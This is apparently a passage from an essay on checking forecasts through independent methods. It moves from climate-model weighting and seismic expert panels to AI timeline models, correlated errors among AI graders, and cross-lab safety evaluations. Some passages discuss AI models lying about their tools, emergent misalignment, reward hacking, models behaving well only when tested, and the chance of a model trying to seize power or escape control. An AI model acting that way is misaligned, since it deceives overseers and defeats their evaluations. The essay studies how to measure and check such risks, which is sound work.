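weight of model *i* ∝ exp(−(*D*ᵢ/*a*)²) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/*b*)²))

*D*ᵢ is model *i*'s distance from the observed climate, *S*ᵢⱼ is its distance from another model *j*, and *a* and *b* set how quickly each effect fades with distance. If a model has an identical twin and no other close relatives, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so each twin gets half the weight it would get alone and the pair counts as one model. The method can't supply a process that every model lacks, and someone has to choose *a*, *b* and the measurements that define distance.

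In the generation of climate models from about 2020, climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranged from 1.8 to 5.6°C. Several models were above 5°C, mostly because of how they represented clouds. Two of those, the British models HadGEM3 and UKESM1, shared the same physical core, so a simple average counted much of the same physics twice. The American model CESM2 simulated an ice age far too cold to fit the geological evidence.

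In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped weighting climate models equally when projecting global temperature. It combined their projections with observed warming and a separate assessment that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2 and 5°C. Scientists could correct the models' projections because they had evidence from outside the models, including temperature records and traces of past climates.

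### When agreement supports a hypothesis

In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker considers three ways agreement among models might matter. It might show that a hypothesis is likely to be true, if there is good reason to expect at least one model in the set to be right. It might justify more confidence, if the models would be much less likely to agree on a false hypothesis than on a true one. Or it might make the evidence more secure, by showing that the result doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption. She concludes that these arguments did not work for the climate models of the time.

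A numerical example illustrates the second route. Suppose you give a hypothesis a 50% chance of being true, and a group of models would agree on it 90% of the time if it were true. If they would agree on it only 1% of the time if it were false, their agreement raises your confidence to 0.90/0.91, or about 99%. If shared mistakes would raise that 1% to 60%, their agreement raises your confidence only to 0.90/1.50, or 60%.

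Dethier, another philosopher, replies that the problem is using agreement as a measure, not the models themselves, which scientists can use in more informative ways. That seems right, because a count of the models that predict less rain leaves out how much less each one predicts and how well it reproduces past droughts.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a non-profit forecasting group, includes a short history of models that predict when AI will reach human level or automate its own development. With a simpler model published by METR in 2026, the main ones are:

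| Model | How it sets the capability required | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors (2020) | Computing needed to train something like a human brain | 2050 |
| Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | As above, adding AI's help with AI research | 2040; with newer data, late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Epoch AI's GATE | As in Davidson's model, adding effects on the economy | 2034 |
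| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Trend in the length of coding tasks AI can do | 2032 |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Guesses about the share of AI research already automated | 2032 |

The last four models seem to agree roughly on the early 2030s, though the dates refer to different milestones. These models are far from independent. Davidson's model and GATE take their requirement from Cotra's method. The METR model simplifies the AI Futures Model and imitates its assumptions about computing power after 2030. Its author, Thomas Kwa, writes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that his parameter values are mostly educated guesses from other models "and asking around".

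All four also use *effective compute*, the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software, to determine how capable AI is. In an August 2026 update, AI Futures Project called the idea that a single number determines capability "increasingly fraught".

The AI Futures Model originally depended on METR's measurements of *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Other forecasts rely on the same series, including those in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. But most of the tasks behind the original series took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they are becoming too short to measure the most capable models.

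The shape of the trend matters even more than the data. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months, so that four doublings take 24 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, four take about 21 months, and the two trends would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. Yet the second trend reaches an infinite time horizon after 60 months, when the first has grown about a thousandfold. Kwa reports that changing the parameter that controls how doubling times change in the AI Futures Model can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

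The August update added two other ways to set the requirement, one extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers and the other extrapolating AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, became slightly more confident as a result. But all three used the same model and the same assumptions about future computing and labour, and each forecaster supplied his own guesses for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at results while choosing values, but that one had already seen the output of a simplified version. By Parker's standard, the three methods might well have agreed even if they were wrong.

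The speed-up method also shows how much depends on one poorly measured input. In its simplest version, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months until the speed-up reaches 20, when AI can do all the coding. Kokotajlo's estimate of the present speed-up is 2, so the remaining time is:

5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

It would be 13 months starting from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 44 months starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound.

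### How earlier forecasts fared

When climate scientists check old projections, they separate mistakes about physics from mistakes about emissions. RealClimate (2019) explains that a model with perfect physics would still predict the wrong temperature if its makers expected too much carbon dioxide, as some did. So scientists also compare how much warming each model predicted for a given change in carbon dioxide and other causes.

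Davidson's model shows why AI forecasters also need to distinguish a model's inputs from its form. Its original forecast of 2040 moved about a decade earlier when people entered newer figures for computing and algorithms, both of which had advanced faster than expected. The shift came from the inputs, so it provides little evidence about whether the model has the right form.

The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed scores for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best model scored 74.5% on a coding benchmark by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, though OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction. Progress in time horizons was 66% of the pace in the original graph, which contained an error, and 104% of the pace in a corrected version. The August update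 put overall progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, but it dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so this figure isn't fully comparable with the earlier 65%.

Changes to the model have shifted its forecasts more than new data has. Rebuilding it in 2025 moved the median date for automated coding three to five years later. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median earlier in response to new evidence, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher explains that she found her January software predictions for 2026 "much too conservative" a month later.

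All these models forecast what AI will be able to do and when. They don't forecast what it will choose to do.

### AI models as graders and forecasters

Developers often use one AI model to grade another. A panel of graders from different companies may be less safe than it seems, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

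Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. They had to judge how two sentences were related, for instance whether one followed from the other, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The two most closely correlated models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from rival companies. Having the models reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but even on the items where people mostly agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

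*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but this is weak evidence that the models forecast in similar ways. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, and can correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two people guess independently at random around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about events that happen half the time. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each guess adds 0.04, so their errors correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86.

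A better test is how much averaging helps. The squared error of an average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If an event happens and two models gave it 60% and 80%, their average squared error is (0.16 + 0.04)/2 = 0.10, the variance is 0.01, and the combined forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches. Averaging improved on the typical model's Brier score, which was above 0.5, by only 0.0047.

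Adding a model can still improve a combined forecast if its forecasts differ from the others. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of five forecasts on 113 questions about world events. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that removing either one lowered the team's score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered it by 1.7 points, though Grok 4 was only third best alone. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the exact figures may not hold for new ones.

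Shared errors can be especially hard to notice in safety work. In OpenAI's simulated deployments, GPT-5 Thinking graded both the forecast and the real conversations. Any misbehaviour it could not detect would be missing from both, so the forecast would look accurate. Adding another grader would help only if it detected misbehaviour that GPT-5 Thinking missed.

### Disagreement that experiments could settle

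Disagreement between forecasters can be as uninformative as agreement. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both run the AI Futures Model with different guesses as inputs, and their forecast dates have not converged. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader asked which milestones would resolve the difference. The replies called the situation "somewhat concerning" but named no milestone.

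Rival theories about how training shapes a model's propensities would be more useful, if each predicted a number for the same experiment before anyone ran it. Suppose one theory predicts that a certain kind of fine-tuning will make 20% of a model's answers misaligned, and another predicts 2%. If 17 of 100 answers turn out misaligned, that result is about five billion times more probable under the first theory than under the second. If both theories had predicted 20%, no result could have favoured one over the other, though the experiment could still have refuted both.

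Parts of such a set exist for emergent misalignment. Chen and colleagues' forecasting methods give probabilities for the same thousands of questions about fine-tuning, so researchers can compare the methods directly. But they summarise the results of earlier training runs and don't represent rival explanations of those results. Wang and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment occurs because fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already contains, but their explanation doesn't specify what percentage of answers will be misaligned after training on new data.

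Researchers could try to turn that explanation into numerical forecasts and do the same for a competing one, such as the idea that models learn separate bad habits from separate kinds of example. If one character is responsible, lying and giving dangerous advice should mostly increase together, whereas if the habits are separate, training could increase one without the other. A single experiment could count against either theory. The differences between the remaining theories' forecasts for more dangerous conditions would then give a rough estimate of the remaining structural uncertainty, though probably too low a one, since those theories could share a mistake.

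## Expert judgement where theory gives no answer

When no theory is precise enough to give a number, decision makers often ask experts for one. In the 1980s, US nuclear regulators found out how much the answer can depend on how people ask. The US Geological Survey had advised them that an earthquake like the one in Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen again there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. Large earthquakes are so rare in that region that scientists don't understand their causes well. Two studies therefore used specialists' judgements to estimate how strongly the ground might shake at dozens of nuclear power stations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one for the regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, did the other.

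The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of danger. But Livermore's average estimates were consistently higher, by orders of magnitude in some cases, according to a review by the National Research Council. Livermore's researchers first traced the gap to differences in the inputs, such as the formulas for ground motion, but that didn't explain why competent scientists with much the same data had chosen such different inputs. Further work at Livermore traced it to how the groups had obtained their experts' judgements, and correcting for this left the estimates differing only by small factors.

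### How one expert can dominate an average

Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of destructive shaking at a site at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 500, which is 200 times the estimate given by four of the five, while the median is 1 in 100,000. The two studies' medians were likewise much closer together than their averages.

Real panels have included experts like the fifth one. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) describes a specialist who was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale would strike throughout the northeastern United States. With equal weights on a panel of five, his view would count for a fifth of the result. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the panel, including the outlier, how many other specialists agree with him. If the answer is one in a hundred, his view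 should get a weight of about 1%. Giving the fifth expert that weight in the example above lowers the average to about 1 in 9,000.

Weighting each view by how many experts hold it is a sensible way to prevent one stubborn expert from setting the building standards for a power station. But the weights only measure how popular a view is, and a popular view can be wrong, as it was when most geologists rejected continental drift.

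### The four levels of a seismic study

Budnitz and his co-authors were the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which two government agencies and the Electric Power Research Institute set up in 1993 after the dispute. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, concluded that differences between such studies came mainly from procedure rather than from earth science. They defined four levels of study, and a project can use a high level for one contentious question and a low level for the rest:

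| Level | Procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | One person or small team, the integrator, reviews the literature and weighs the competing models |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts the experts behind those models |
| 3 | The integrator brings the experts together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts weighs the models, and a facilitator combines their judgements |

The committee wanted everyone to know their role. A *proponent* argues for one hypothesis, as scientists usually do. An *evaluator* listens to the proponents, challenges them and decides how much weight each hypothesis deserves. At Level 4, each evaluator first gives a personal view and then estimates what the whole informed community would think. The facilitator may ask evaluators to explain an argument they reject until the person who made it is satisfied with the explanation.

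The panel doesn't have to agree on which model is right. In the committee's trial workshops, experts who would each have picked a different model gave very similar weights to the full set. Their disagreement had looked larger when each could name only one model.

The aim is to capture the centre, body and range of expert opinion, which are roughly the best estimate, the bulk of the plausible values, and the extremes that someone could still defend. In the 1998 account, this meant the views that the informed technical community would hold. In its 2018 guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refers instead to "technically defensible interpretations", which puts more emphasis on the quality of the arguments. It also requires enough documentation for others to reproduce the analysis, and independent reviewers who follow the work from the start. US nuclear operators used Level 3 studies to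 reassess their sites after the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

If two panels that follow this procedure reach similar results, regulators can be more confident that the result doesn't depend on who ran the study. Although they still can't check an estimate of shaking that occurs once in ten thousand years, they could check how well the experts estimate other things.

### Cooke's classical model

In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a way to do this that is now called the classical model. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the analysts want answered. The calibration questions come from the same field, and the analysts know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing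 the true value.

An expert who answers ten calibration questions should expect one true value to fall outside her ranges. If her ranges are right, the chances of zero, one and two misses are about 0.35, 0.39 and 0.19. That leaves a chance of about 0.07 for three or more, which is her accuracy score if she misses three. The full method also checks how the true values fall around her medians. A second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. The product of the two scores determines her weight.

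Here is a simplified example with three experts and invented informativeness scores:

| Expert | Misses out of 10 | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 86% |
| B | 3 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.105 | 14% |
| C | 5 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.006 | 0 |

C gets no weight because the method drops experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. Suppose the target question is whether a dam will leak within 50 years, and A, B and C put the chance at 2%, 10% and 60%. A simple average gives 24%, and the weighted average gives about 3%.

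*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collects results from 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Only 133 of the experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, so expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee knowing how uncertain to be about it. In 42 of the 49 studies, weighting experts by their performance on about 80% of the calibration questions gave better results on the remaining questions than weighting them equally.

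They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck, by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

These results are good evidence that some experts are persistently better than others. The case for weighting experts by their performance is weaker. On the held-out questions, equal weights had a slightly better average accuracy score, 0.54 compared with 0.43, but performance weights scored better overall because they gave narrower ranges. Someone deciding whether a power station is safe might well prefer the wider ranges. Performance weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight experts received some weight on at least one set of training questions, and seven of them received no weight on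 some sets and all of it on others.

Cooke invented the method he was testing, and other specialists, including Winkler, have doubted that performance weights are superior. A more basic limitation is that the tests use calibration questions. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, researchers can rarely check the answers to the target questions.

### When experts expect human-level AI

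The largest regular survey of this kind about AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. It questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

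- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The survey asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, assuming that this happened before 2100. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that it would happen before 2100. Combining the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of such agreement by 2050, though no single expert may have given both figures.

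Asking experts to predict what a panel will agree on gives a vague question a definite answer, but people may report the result as if the experts had forecast the outcome itself. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to revise its earlier report because of an error involving this kind of framing. The seismic committee avoided the confusion by recording each expert's own view separately from their estimate of the community's view.

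The June update also gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures seem to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, which is only part of the total. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across all their questions. If each expert's uncertainty has a standard deviation of ten years and disagreement adds an equal variance, the total standard deviation is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 years.

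### How 421 forecasters did on 2025

Some shorter forecasts have already come due. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest, predicted AI progress up to the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
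| Score on Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters did fairly well on the benchmarks and worse on AI's effects in the world. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. Their median probability of an increase was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, though three questions are too few to conclude much from.

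Forecasts can also go out of date quickly. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert predicted that AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 80% reliability, would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

### Asking what an AI system would do

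None of these questions is about how an AI system would behave if it had a real chance to take power. The rating for autonomy comes closest, since it covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown. But a forecaster could predict that rating correctly by expecting better coding skills, without knowing anything about a model's goals. Three quarters of the 421 forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Each estimate combines the machines' abilities, their behaviour and people's responses into one number.

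Researchers could use Cooke's method to ask about propensities separately. To calibrate, they could ask experts to predict the results of unpublished experiments, such as how often a new model will lie about its tools or how many of its answers will be misaligned after a certain kind of fine-tuning. The target question would be how often the model would take a real opportunity to escape human control.

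It isn't obvious that anyone is an expert on how AI systems will behave in cases that cannot be tested. Colson and Cooke say that expert judgement suits quantities that scientists could measure in principle but not in practice, such as the toxicity of a new substance in humans. They consider it unsuitable where there is no relevant expertise or related measurements, as with the behaviour of a god. They also cite a warning that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. Today's models provide related measurements for future systems, much as animals do for human toxicity, but expert judgement becomes less suitable the more a future system differs from today's models.

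### Whether a good record carries over

Epoch AI's results show one way that calibration could fail. Forecasters who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later. Cooke's method would therefore give the two groups similar weights and leave their disagreement about the long run as large as before. The same could happen with propensities. An expert who thinks that models have good values and one who thinks the models are waiting for a better opportunity would give the same answers to calibration questions based on safe tests.

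SSHAC's approach has a different problem, because it needs an informed community to represent. Half of AI Digest's forecasters expected machines to surpass people at every task, apparently including physical ones, by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a date 20 years later, even though the milestone left out physical work. The choice of panel could matter more than the discussion among its members. A change in forecasts over time may also only show that different people are answering, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out. The institute deals with this by comparing the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both 2025 and 2026.

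AI experts also share sources and incentives. The people who know most about the newest models often work for the companies that sell them, and outsiders rely heavily on what those companies publish. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders may have been exaggerating, or they may have had information that the panel lacked. Seismic panels reduce this problem by giving every expert the same data. For an AI panel to do the same, companies would have to show it their confidential results.

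An average can also hide a split between two groups of experts. If half of a panel puts the chance that a certain model would try to seize power at 0.1% and half puts it at 50%, the average is about 25%, an estimate that no one on the panel holds. A facilitator could give a lone outlier a small weight, but could not do the same to half of the profession. An honest report would give the two estimates separately, with the reasons for each.

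A company deciding whether to release the model would probably find a range from 0.1% to 50% less useful than a single number. But it would have to rely on somebody's judgement anyway, and if that judgement were an undocumented guess, nobody could later work out which assumption had been wrong. Livermore's researchers could find out why the two earthquake studies disagreed because both groups had recorded their questions and the experts' answers. Writing down the range would not make it narrower, and the company would still have to decide whether to release a model that half of the experts gave an even chance of trying to seize power.

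## Independent laboratories that check each other's predictions

The problem with the earthquake estimates was discovered only because two organisations had studied the same power stations separately. The United States permanently funds this kind of duplication for nuclear warheads. Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, can each design a warhead's nuclear parts, and each has its own staff and its own computer programs for simulating an explosion.

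### How the weapons laboratories check each other

Los Alamos designed the first atomic bombs. The US government opened a second laboratory, Livermore, in 1952, after the physicist Edward Teller and others argued that a competitor would speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. Now that neither laboratory can test its weapons by exploding them, each is the best-qualified critic of the other's work.

The laboratories assess every type of warhead once a year. According to *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the team responsible for a warhead analyses it first. The analysis then goes through several levels of internal review, including one by a "red team" with members from the other laboratories and from outside. Advisers to the military command that controls the weapons review the analysis separately. Some of these advisers are retired designers.

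By law, each laboratory's director also writes a separate letter that says, among other things, whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing. The secretaries of energy and defence can add comments, but they must send the letters to the president unchanged. A director with doubts about a warhead can therefore tell the president, even if everyone else involved disagrees.

Sometimes one laboratory looks after a weapon the other designed. Los Alamos designed the nuclear parts of the W80, a cruise missile warhead, but Livermore studies how age and temperature affect them. The National Research Council committee that examined the laboratories' methods wanted more cross-checking, with each laboratory applying its own "codes, methodologies, and philosophies" to the other's warheads. It thought outsiders could review the laboratories' approach but not do their own analysis, because few people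 elsewhere have the expertise. Since about 2010, the two laboratories have had teams that independently assess each other's warheads.

It is less clear how many errors this duplication has caught. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* concludes that different ways of estimating uncertainty can improve the method for judging safety margins, and that the laboratories should keep exploring them. But different definitions only made it harder for the laboratories to understand each other, and the report told them to agree on common terms.

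The committee's summary lists no mistakes that one laboratory found in the other's work. The clearest successes the committee reported came from Los Alamos's analysis of its own W88 warhead, which led to two design changes and settled a problem open for nine years. But much of the record is secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that cross-checking finds little.

### Four kinds of independence

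A checker can be independent in some ways and not in others:

- *Method*: it uses different tools or a different theory.
- *Data*: it gathers its own evidence, or at least chooses what to look at.
- *Incentive*: it doesn't gain from one answer rather than another.
- *Authority to publish*: it can report what it found without anyone's permission.

Los Alamos and Livermore have separate methods, but they adjust their programs to fit much the same archive of past explosions. Sharing data can prevent one laboratory from catching the other's errors. In 1954 Los Alamos expected its Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. The designers had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would hardly react. A second laboratory with a different program would have made the same error if it had shared that assumption.

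The laboratories compete for work but depend on the same government agency for money, so their incentives are mixed. Their directors can reach the president without interference, but the public doesn't see most of what the directors write.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public interface, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

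OpenAI found that the Claude models were very good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it. They were less good than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while the OpenAI models refused less often and invented more. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved best and the other three OpenAI models were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

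The exercise also revealed faults in the tests. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI's testers developed some of their attacks against OpenAI's own models, so those attacks could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic's tests covered some situations that OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing.

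A second set of methods has these benefits, but each company tested a finished model that the public already used, and neither published a forecast of what the other would find. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes Anthropic's researchers calling the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator, had much deeper access when it investigated whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the data covered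 unreleased models, but that METR neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Anthropic's staff had estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but Brinsa reports that METR gave this little weight. Someone who prepares an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for the computers to run it.

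Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that was not public, redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. METR was free to disclose all this, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

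Access to private documents revealed a problem that outsiders could not have seen. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that it was plausible the company had already exceeded that factor. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

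METR had also found fault with Anthropic's previous report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It found that a staff survey cited in the report provided little support, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Both reviews show that a checker with the original documents can catch errors, although neither tested a prediction about how a model would behave.

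Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI companies' staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The point about authority is clearly right. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticising redactions could cost it future access. Its published criticisms suggest that these pressures haven't silenced it, but nobody can tell what it might have said without them.

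### Government institutes and the EU Code

Government institutes have no products to sell. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but they relied on the companies to grant access voluntarily. METR, a non-profit evaluator, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so agreement among the three might partly reflect METR's views.

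The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a suitable evaluator after an early search. These companies also promise not to retaliate against independent researchers who publish their findings and follow certain rules.

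The Code separately requires a company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier of risk its models have reached so far, and to explain its assumptions. But it does not require the outside evaluators to produce their own estimate. Companies may even base their estimates on forecasts made jointly with other developers, which would save effort but make it more likely that they all make the same mistake.

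Measured against the four kinds of independence, the arrangements compare roughly like this:

| Arrangement | Method | Data | Incentive | Authority to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore | Separate programs | Mostly shared | Rivals with one funder | Directors' letters reach the president unchanged |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each used its own tests | Own test results, no training data | Commercial rivals, but both gain if AI looks safe | Each published its own report |
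| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | METR's analysis, partly of Anthropic's own index | Supplied by Anthropic | No payment, but needs future access | Conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |
| Government institutes | Own tests | Depends on voluntary access | No products to sell | Depends on agreements with companies |
| EU Code | Outside evaluators' tests | The company must give adequate access | The company chooses the evaluators | Reports go to the AI Office |

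### A second team that forecasts

In all the AI arrangements, outsiders test a model that already exists or examine a company's account of its progress. To check a company's ability to predict behaviour, a second team would have to make the same prediction from the same information before anyone knew the result:

1. The company gives both teams its training plan, samples of the training data, the rules for rewarding the model, and the records of earlier models.
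2. Each team forecasts the same quantities, such as how often the new model will lie about its tools, without seeing the other's figures.
3. Both teams preregister their forecasts before training begins.
4. A third party measures the behaviour of the finished model and scores both forecasts.

The comparison would be useful even before step 4. If one team predicted 20 lies per 100,000 answers and the other predicted 200, the company could run a small experiment to find out why before it paid for the full training run. OpenAI had no such warning before its forecast for calculator hacking went badly wrong. A second team with its own simulation software might not have made the same error.

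METR came close to this position at Anthropic because, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the data it saw included forecasts of a future model's results. METR could have written down its own forecasts alongside them, but it published none.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Rival forecasts avoid part of this problem, since the teams have to agree only on what to count and can use different methods. They would still need a trustworthy count, and a model that behaved well only during tests would mislead both teams and the third party.

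### Secrecy, rivalry and shared methods

Los Alamos can show Livermore its designs because the government owns the secrets and has cleared both staffs to see them. Anthropic can hardly show OpenAI its training plans, because the two companies compete. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about training among the things the company can't share publicly, and it would least want a rival's staff to see that information.

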